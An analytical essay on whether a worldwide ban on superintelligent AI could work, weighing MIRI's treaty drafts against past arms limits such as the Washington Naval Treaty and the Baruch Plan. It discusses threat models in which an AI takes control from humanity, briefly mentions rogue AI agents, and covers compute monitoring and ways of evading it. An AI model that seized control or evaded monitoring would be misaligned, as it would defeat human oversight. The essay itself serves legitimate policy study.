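# What past technology bans show about whether a worldwide halt to AI development could work

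## What a worldwide AI halt would require, and why both sides argue from history

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists yet, but several AI companies have said they intend to build one. A growing number of scientists, campaigners and politicians want governments to forbid it. They are asking for a halt, meaning a worldwide, enforced stop to AI development beyond a set level, lasting years or decades. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that would ban superintelligent AI.

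The fear starts from how developers make these systems. An automated training process tunes hundreds of billions of numbers until the model performs well, whereas programmers write ordinary software line by line. Nobody can inspect those numbers and tell how the model would act in circumstances unlike its training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a system much more capable than people, with goals that nobody chose, could permanently take control from humanity, and that extinction would plausibly follow. They report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, is more pessimistic, and its *Summary* of the proposal describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome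 if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

Nobody can test a halt in advance, so both sides argue from precedents, past cases in which states, companies or scientists held back a technology that someone had reason to want, or tried to and failed. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the world's chemical weapons inspectorate, make the hopeful argument that governments have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

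### The MIRI treaty drafts

The most detailed plan for a halt is MIRI's, which has two versions. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues published the fuller version in November 2025.

Both limit compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. States would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Under the November draft, a developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could keep running their existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The ceiling would forbid developers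 to repeat some training runs they have already done. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by the middle of 2025.

To enforce the limits, governments would control the chips. Within 120 days they would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips, register it, and place it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. A hidden cluster of that size could reach 10^22 FLOP, the level that calls for monitoring, in about a week, but would need two years to reach the forbidden level of 10^24.

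Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres of 10,000 chips or more. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and concede that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. To find clusters that are above the 16-chip line but too small for a foreign power to spot from outside, they rely on sales records, domestic police and whistleblowers. For these smaller clusters, each government would largely have to police itself.

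The plan also restricts research, which its designers say they regret. They use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in five years sixteen H100s could do in three days what now takes them two years, and inspectors could not watch every cluster of that size. Governments would therefore ban work on more efficient general-purpose training, on training methods designed to escape monitoring, and on better AI chips, but would not restrict narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. They would also interview researchers and track where they work.

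The two drafts differ most over who is in charge. In the earlier one, a new international agency answers to a council of fifteen states, and a majority of the council can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. In the November version, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. The host country would still have 24 hours to open a site, up to 20 times a year, but the consensus rule would let either superpower block an inspection on its own soil. Each would then rely on its national technical means, the satellites, sensors and intelligence it uses to watch other states without entering their territory.

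The agreement would allow force as a last resort. If a state or company appears to be working towards superintelligence, and sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council fail, a party to the agreement may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. The same would apply to states that never joined or that left. A departing state would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. This is meant to prevent breakout, in which a state leaves or breaks an agreement and reaches the forbidden capability before others can respond.

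The halt is in principle a moratorium, which would end when some condition is met. The suggested conditions include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist, that the world would forgo useful AI, and that the United States would give up its lead. They also based the plan on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research on their own. If that judgement, now more than a year old, no longer holds, inspectors would have to monitor not only which new models developers train but also what existing models work on, which Scher and colleagues call a much harder task.

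### The precedents MIRI cites

After nearly every article of the November draft comes a note on its precedents. The main borrowings are these:

| Part of the AI agreement | Precedent | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Promise not to build superintelligence | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force 1970 | Nuclear-armed states undertook not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others make them |
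| Numerical ceilings on training | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922; Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Naval powers limited warship tonnage and scrapped ships; the US and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons |
| Registering and gathering chips | START I, 1991 | The US and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of strategic arms and admitted inspectors |
| Monitoring chip factories | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants and could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, large vehicles leaving |
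| Export bans on chips | Nuclear Suppliers Group; the West's Cold War export controls | Supplier states jointly withheld sensitive goods |
| Constant checks on chip use | Safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Accounting, cameras, seals and inspections to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons |
| Limits on research | US Atomic Energy Act, 1946; Asilomar conference, 1975 | US law made nuclear weapons data secret by default; biologists agreed to forgo some gene-splicing experiments |
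| Tracking researchers | International Science and Technology Center, 1994 | Gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work |
| Challenge inspections, settling disputes | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | Any member may request an inspection of any site in another member's territory |
| Force as a last resort | UN Charter, Chapter VII; the campaigns against Iraq's and Iran's weapons programmes | Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes |

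Each mechanism has existed somewhere, but no agreement on the list contains all of them. The last row consists mostly of actions states took against an unwilling target. Scher and colleagues say that the duties of a departing state go beyond what they could readily find in the historical record.

MIRI's researchers are fairly careful about what the list proves. They write that precedent demonstrates "that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective", and their reasons for expecting it to work are mostly specific to AI. Aaron Scher made the same point more loosely in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. He used comparisons with the NPT, the weapons conventions and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals to answer the charge that regulating AI is a crazy idea, not to reassure anyone that states know exactly how to do it.

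### Who argues what

Other advocates rely more on history. Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, urged governments in September 2026 not to wait for another warning shot, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. He had made a historical argument that June in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Miotti (2026) grants that rivalry with China leaves little appetite for cooperation, but replies that people once had the same doubts about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that no country has used one in war since 1945. This reply conflates nonproliferation with non-use. Nonproliferation concerns who acquires the bomb, and several states have acquired it since the NPT. Non-use is a separate achievement, and a less relevant one if the danger lies in building a superintelligence at all. *Wouldn't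 some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the MIRI book, conflates the two in the same way when it gives North Korea as its example of prudence, since North Korea has not fired its nuclear weapons but broke international law to build them.

In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, cites the nuclear treaty of the 1980s, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's nations have ratified, and British rules on in vitro fertilisation, which he gives as an example of regulating early. The ratification figure shows that states will sign a treaty, but not what they do afterwards.

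NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, worries mainly about what rivals would do after signing an agreement. It argues that China would gladly sign limits on AI, because American courts would enforce them on American companies while the Communist Party made sure that nobody in China obeyed. It cites Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control as precedents. This argument assumes that rivals would agree to limits, which conflicts with the common objection that they never would.

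Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and has since founded the company AMI Labs, rejects the premise that AI threatens human survival. In an interview with Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on "leaky and horribly designed" test environments. In Seoul on October 12, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Jets are also a historical precedent, since they were dangerous and engineers made them safe without a halt. If LeCun is right, it hardly matters whether a halt is feasible. His view also makes a halt less feasible if leaders accept it, because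 MIRI expects states to sign once their leaders understand the threat, and those leaders will not think there is one.

Some arms control specialists fall between these camps. They consider a total ban on military AI unworkable but think narrower bans are possible. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) reviewed past weapons bans and concluded that narrower bans could work if states are clear about which uses they have banned. But they studied AI in weapons, while a ban on superintelligence would apply to its development, mostly by private companies.

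### What a precedent could prove

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims: that states can agree to a halt, that they can keep it, and that they can keep it well enough for the particular danger AI poses. Hunt's ratification figure supports only the first claim. NIPP's cases, if they hold up, count against the second. Both sides can cite the NPT. Its defenders credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea built them after withdrawing. That record may count as success for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues write that, for superintelligence, a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

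That is a severe standard. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that ten states could each mount a secret project, and that each had a 1% chance a year of succeeding. The chance that none had succeeded after thirty years would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Good inspections and the threat of force would lower the yearly risk, but an agreement that looks excellent in any given year can still be likely to fail over decades. Even so, a halt that fails after fifteen years gives researchers fifteen years to work on alignment, and Scher and colleagues allow that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. What counts as working "well enough" therefore depends on how much time the world needs.

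How much a past case tells us about AI also depends on who wanted the technology and how badly. A ban on a weapon that few generals wanted is poor evidence about a ban on a technology that promises great wealth or military advantage. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that the harms of dual-use information technologies, those with both civilian and military uses, are hard to picture, so leaders feel little urgency to control them, especially where control means giving up a national advantage. Whether a substitute existed also matters, because a company that can sell something else loses little by obeying a ban.

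A halt would also require verification, which means checking that others are keeping the agreement. The states that banned nuclear tests in 1963 left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. The number of actors who must comply matters too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries made a pact without global enforcement, they estimate that someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

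Finally, a single breach could do more harm under an AI halt than under a naval treaty. A navy that secretly builds a few heavy cruisers gains an edge, but its rivals can respond by building some too. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, no one would have the chance to respond once someone built it.

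## Arms limits before 1945: the Hague declarations and the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1899 delegates from 26 states met at The Hague, at the Russian tsar's invitation, to discuss disarmament and the laws of war. They could not agree to limit armies or navies, but they adopted three declarations against particular weapons: explosives dropped from balloons, shells that spread poison gas, and bullets that expand inside the body. In 1922 five naval powers went much further and agreed in Washington to scrap dozens of battleships they had built or were building.

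### The Hague declarations

The balloon declaration forbade dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", but only for five years. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* lists Germany, France, Russia, Italy, Japan and Austria-Hungary among the states that ratified it. Britain did not join. The ban expired on 4 September 1905, after the Wright brothers had flown. A Red Cross note in *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, says that progress in flying had made the great powers more reserved about the ban. A second Hague conference renewed it in 1907, but Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the renewal.

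The renewed ban was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so it is still formally in force. It has had almost no effect, because it binds its parties only in wars with one another. Neither Italy nor Germany had accepted the renewal when Italian airmen bombed Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911 and a German airship bombed Liège in August 1914. States were willing to give up bombing from the air while it was mostly speculation, but no longer once it looked useful.

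The ban on expanding bullets was much more successful. Britain, whose arsenal at Dum Dum near Calcutta had made such bullets for colonial wars, at first refused to sign. It joined both the bullet and the gas declarations on 30 August 1907 (UK Foreign Office, *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague*, 1907). Armies have mostly kept to fully jacketed rifle bullets ever since. They gave up little, since an ordinary bullet also puts a soldier out of action. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that whether arms control succeeds depends partly on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horror. By that measure, expanding bullets were easy to ban.

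The Hague declaration on gas had no end date, and Germany and France had both ratified it, but its wording was narrow. The text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross covers only projectiles whose "sole object" is to spread gas. In the first winter of the First World War, German gunners fired shells that combined an irritant with shrapnel or explosive, and so arguably had a second object. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the French lines. Defenders of the attack pointed out that cylinders are not projectiles. A separate Hague rule that forbade poison of any kind did not prevent the attack.

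Britain responded with chlorine at Loos in September 1915, and both sides were soon firing the gas shells that the declaration plainly forbade. Gas is usually estimated to have killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war. The declaration would have lapsed in 1917 anyway, because its terms stopped binding the parties once a state outside it joined the fighting, and the United States had never signed.

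### The Geneva Protocol and the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 dropped the language about projectiles and banned any use of poison gas or bacteriological weapons in war. It did not ban making or storing these weapons, and states agreed to stop doing so only in much later treaties. Britain, France and others also reserved the right to retaliate, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first. The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1975.

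The main powers fought the Second World War with large stocks of gas and hardly used it against one another on the battlefield, although Nazi Germany murdered vast numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps. Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint. Germany made thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than any chemical weapon the Allies had. In 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist at the company IG Farben, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make it too. Ambros was wrong, but Hitler could not be sure of that. When Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to study gas attacks on Germany, they advised that gas would not decide the war and that Germany would answer in kind.

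Commanders also doubted that gas was worth the trouble. It had suited trench warfare, but a moving army would have to cross ground it had contaminated itself. The German army still depended on horses, which are hard to protect from gas.

It is harder to say how much the Protocol itself contributed. Italy had ratified it, yet from late 1935 sprayed and bombed Ethiopians with mustard gas. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas repeatedly in China. Neither victim could retaliate with gas, which suggests that the Protocol did little to restrain countries that had no retaliation to fear. However, President Roosevelt publicly ruled out first use in 1943, and the United States kept to that while its troops took heavy losses against Japanese island garrisons that had little means of retaliating. Revulsion against gas had probably also discouraged officers from planning to use it between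 the wars. Both deterrence and the norm against gas had an effect, but Ethiopia and China suggest that deterrence was stronger.

The fact that some states refrained from using gas is weak evidence that an AI halt could work, because those states already had gas and could punish one another for using it.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The naval treaty is a closer parallel, because it limited what states could own and build. After the First World War the three largest naval powers were all planning to expand their fleets. Japan's parliament had voted for a fleet of eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, and the United States Congress had approved the largest naval programme in the country's history. On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three stop building such ships, and he specified which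 ships each navy should scrap.

The treaty that followed, signed on 6 February 1922, capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The ceilings below come from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), and the last column counts the ships in the tables printed by the UK Foreign Office (1924).

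| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships to scrap or cancel at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 28: 15 completed, 13 under construction |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 24: 20 completed, 4 under construction or planned |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 24: 10 completed, 6 under construction, 8 planned |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | None |
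| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | None |

The Washington Naval Treaty set a 5:5:3 ratio for the capital ship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan, with France and Italy at about 1.7 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the five powers agreed not to start building any capital ships for ten years.

The treaty named almost every ship to be scrapped, including Britain's HMS *Dreadnought*, which had set off the pre-war battleship race, and America's *Washington*, which was about three-quarters finished. To scrap a ship, a navy had to remove its guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and either its armour or its engines within six months, and sink it, break it up or convert it into a target within eighteen months. There were no inspectors. Governments told one another the dates and dimensions of new ships and relied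 on attachés, newspapers and spies for other information. According to a history by the U.S. Naval Institute, the navies scrapped their ships precisely as the treaty directed.

The three powers had strong reasons to sign. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, points out that Britain had already cut its navy on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, said privately that Japan had no chance of building its planned fleet and that he wanted to scrap the plan. Costlow concludes that arms control usually confirms decisions governments have already made. Costlow is an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that also warns against AI agreements with China.

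The Washington Naval Treaty took hard bargaining. Japanese naval leaders considered 70% of American strength the minimum for their security but settled for 60%. In exchange, they won a ban on new fortifications across much of the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines, which would make it harder for an American fleet to attack Japan. They also judged that Japan could not outbuild the United States if the conference failed. American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables and had a good idea of how far its negotiators would give way.

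### Competition moves to cruisers and carriers

The treaty ended the race in battleships but did not limit submarines or the number of cruisers, although Hughes told the conference that it "absolutely ends" the naval race. Cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, were limited only to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns per ship. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a website on naval history, Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, and the quarrel grew so heated that the delegates gave up on limiting the total. Submarines were left unlimited because France and others opposed a ban.

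The navies built cruisers up to the maximum size. Costlow cites the historian Sadao Asada, who found that Japan led the world in heavy cruiser design in these years and intended the ships as substitutes for battleships. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to close the gap but broke down over cruisers. The London treaty of 1930 closed it after eight years by capping cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan. It also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. The treaty met violent opposition in Japan, where a nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed it through.

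Aircraft carriers were a different kind of substitute. The treaty capped them, but it also let each power convert two capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped. The American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga* were all on the 1922 scrapping lists but became carriers instead. *Akagi* and *Kaga* took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor, where aircraft sank or crippled much of the American battle line. Carriers would surely have developed without the treaty, but it supplied large hulls for them and gave navies a reason to experiment. In 1925 the head of the US Navy recommended more carrier aviation, partly to make up for the Pacific bases the treaty had forbidden.

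### Overweight ships and Japan's exit

Some countries cheated, mostly over weight. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by well over a thousand tons. Japan declared its *Mogami*-class cruisers, built under the London limits, at 8,500 tons, but they displaced well over 10,000. The United States also stretched the rules. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* exceeded their 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, which the navy justified with a clause meant for adding protection to existing ships.

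These breaches were small, though critics of arms control can fairly cite them. They made individual ships somewhat better than they would have been within the limits, but did not give any power a secret battleship. Almost all the cheating was on the weight of ships, which foreign observers could not easily measure, rather than on the number of ships, which they could count in harbour.

The treaty ended because Japan used its withdrawal clause, not because of cheating. From the end of 1934, any party could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Japan gave notice that December. Admirals who saw the 60% ratio as a humiliation had gained influence over its government, which now demanded equality with Britain and the United States. Japanese delegates walked out of a last conference in London on 15 January 1936, and the treaty expired on 31 December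 that year. It had lasted almost fifteen years from signature, or a little over thirteen from its entry into force.

By then the other powers were not trying very hard to save the naval limits. According to the Naval Institute's history, governments in the 1920s had thought that cutting arms spending would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they thought that raising it would. When Japan walked out, the *Los Angeles Times* wrote, "So now for a naval race!"

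Costlow makes the more serious charge that the treaty helped bring on the Pacific war. Congress expected further limits and was slow to pay even for the ships the treaty allowed. By 1941, Japan's leaders saw a chance to strike before the United States caught up. But the treaty did not require Congress to build fewer ships than it allowed. If treaties mostly ratify what governments have already decided, as Costlow also argues, then governments deserve much of the blame for the navy's weakness.

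### What each side can claim

MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty for two fairly modest points. The notes to the draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* point out that the naval powers named the ships to be scrapped. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. The record supports both points. Rival powers destroyed expensive weapons on schedule, even though one of them already regarded another as its most likely enemy. Neither the United States nor Japan laid down a new battleship between 1922 and 1937, which for advocates of a halt is probably the most encouraging fact in the case.

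The comparison weakens because AI chips are harder to count than battleships. The negotiators in Washington could write their lists because everyone already knew what battleships existed. Governments drawing up a register of AI chips would first have to find them, which is hard for the smaller clusters. Even ships could be partly hidden. After the treaty lapsed, Japan built the *Yamato*, which displaced well over 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, and hid it so well behind screens that American intelligence did not learn its true size until after the war.

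Slow construction also made the treaty safer to sign. Japan completed the *Yamato* seven years after giving notice that it would leave, and its rivals used that time to rearm. If a state left an AI agreement with its chips intact, the others would have months to respond instead of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and recommends a notice period of the same length so that a member could leave in time to stay ahead of a rival outside the agreement.

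The critics' best evidence is that the Washington Naval Treaty limited one measure of strength and navies shifted their effort to cruisers, which the limit did not cover. Finke expects the same of a ceiling on training compute, which would not pause AI development by itself because training data and algorithms would keep improving. MIRI would therefore restrict research as well, but its definition of controlled methods excludes those that do not alter a trained model, such as prompting. Scher and colleagues concede that models that improve by computing for longer as they answer may be an early sign that huge training runs are becoming less important. Developers who could no longer train larger models would have good reason to work on methods that improve a model without retraining it.

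## The Baruch Plan and the hydrogen bomb: two attempts to stop nuclear weapons at the start

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if all countries put the dangerous parts of nuclear energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused. Three years later a committee of leading American scientists advised their government not to develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that nobody had yet built. President Truman overruled them.

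### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, turned to five consultants to prepare his country's position. They were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Their plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, appeared that March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

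The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, and concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Producing fuel for power stations involves much of the same work as producing explosive for bombs, so a country could keep its promise for years and still be most of the way to a weapon. They cited an estimate that a single plant for separating bomb-grade uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also have to keep track of where scientists worked. Able people would not want such a dreary job, and inspectors could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Fear that a rival was cheating would also tempt governments to cheat first.

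Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority, rather than national governments, do the dangerous work. It would own the world's uranium mines, the plants that made bomb material and the larger reactors, and would license safer uses. Nobody else could lawfully run such a plant, so finding one would be an unmistakable warning. The scheme depended on a physical bottleneck, uranium, without which no chain reaction is possible.

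The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, others would have time to seize those on theirs. The consultants were trying to rule out a surprise attack, and accepted that no authority could stop a determined state from ever making a bomb.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report relied too heavily on "denaturing", which meant mixing nuclear fuel with another isotope so that it would not explode. Denaturing does not work reliably, and scientists criticised the idea within weeks.

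The consultants left the order of the handover to negotiation. But in the section on the transition, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they reassured American readers that the United States would still have bomb plants on its territory at every stage, and so would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down. Acheson added in his covering letter that the country would not have to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. A Soviet delegate was still quoting that letter against the Americans more than three years later, according to United Nations minutes.

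### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, the consultants had said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, but Baruch thought punishing violations was the most important issue.

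Baruch proposed penalties for possessing a bomb or bomb material, for seizing one of the Authority's plants and for obstructing its work, in his speech of 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). No great power would be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Baruch wanted a quick response to violations because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once a system of control was working.

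*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode for AI governance, describes a less visible change in which Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and the United States gave nothing comparable in return. The paper calls this a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could learn what it wanted and then abandon the process, giving up little.

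Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. They would punish violations under their own laws, and the veto would remain. Under this plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. Using Stalin's papers, the historian David Holloway describes the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. A scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control of atomic energy, with inspection bodies. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote.

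The UN commission voted ten to none on 30 December to adopt its report, which included Baruch's principles. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946), in the *New York Herald Tribune* article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the vote a triumph for the American plan and described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement. That was much too hopeful. Gromyko had asked again that day for a convention banning the bomb, while the commission's report made the ban one part of a wider control treaty. The commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the council never adopted the plan.

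### Why it failed

The public debate was mostly about the veto, which mattered least. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, all saw that war would be the only serious punishment if a great power broke the treaty, and that a UN vote would not decide whether countries went to war.

The order of the steps was much harder to settle. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: the Americans didn't know how far its science had progressed or how much uranium it had. Under the plan, Moscow would have had to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Inspectors would also have found the sites that American bombers would need to hit. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow like a threat to its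 existence.

American officials also saw little need to hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was secretly buying up the world's uranium, and few people knew enough to challenge his estimate. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior scientists, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

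Distrust grew quickly during 1946. News of Soviet atomic spies broke in February, and the two governments quarrelled over Iran, Turkey and eastern Europe. In Washington, international control got caught up in a partisan fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme, which took up much of the scientists' energy. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of the year the American government was negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviet government was also negotiating mainly for propaganda, though it had some hope of learning about the American programme.

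A better negotiator would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not either. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several of these causes might each have been enough on its own. They admit that they know much more about American thinking than about Soviet thinking.

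The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to impose control by force, though several generals wanted a preventive war and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening one. The public was tired of fighting, the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners did not know where to aim them. A strike would probably have started a general war in Europe. This is an awkward precedent for MIRI's last resort, because the world's only nuclear power expected its rival to arm and still decided that preventing it by force was not worth it.

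### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light ones, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like. After the Soviet test of 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and others pressed for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American bombs, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, which met at the end of October.

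The eight members present thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They unanimously advised against it, but wrote two annexes about what the country should do instead.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed the majority annex. They wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb without asking for anything in return, as an example that might limit "the totality of war". They wrote that the weapon could destroy so much that it might become a weapon of genocide. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they argued, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

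In the minority annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly, as "an evil thing considered in any light". But they tied American restraint to a pledge not to develop the bomb, which the United States would invite other countries to join. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect a test. The United States had just detected the Soviet atomic test with aircraft that collected radioactive dust over the Pacific.

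Truman never put the pledge to Moscow. On 31 January 1950 he met his three advisers on the question, Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. When the advisers said yes, he replied, despite Lilienthal's misgivings, that the United States had no choice. Nobody yet knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. Calculations that year showed that Teller's design would probably fail, and he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam didn't find one that worked until early 1951.

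Some of the same people tried again in 1952. The first full test was due three days before the presidential election. A State Department panel on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer and including Bush, proposed postponing it so that the next president could seek an agreement that neither side would test. Bush thought such an agreement would need no separate policing, because each side would know immediately if the other broke it. Senior officials rejected the idea in October, and the defence secretary, Robert Lovett, wanted any papers about it destroyed. The test went ahead on 1 November, and the explosion was about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

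### Was mutual restraint ever available?

The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied on the Manhattan Project, described American ideas for the bomb to Soviet intelligence. That June the Soviet government ordered further research, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov joined it. Soviet scientists exploded a device with some fusion fuel in August 1953 and a two-stage bomb like the American one in November 1955.

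Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin from developing the hydrogen bomb. He believed Stalin and his circle would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This is strong evidence against the majority's hope that the United States could lead by example.

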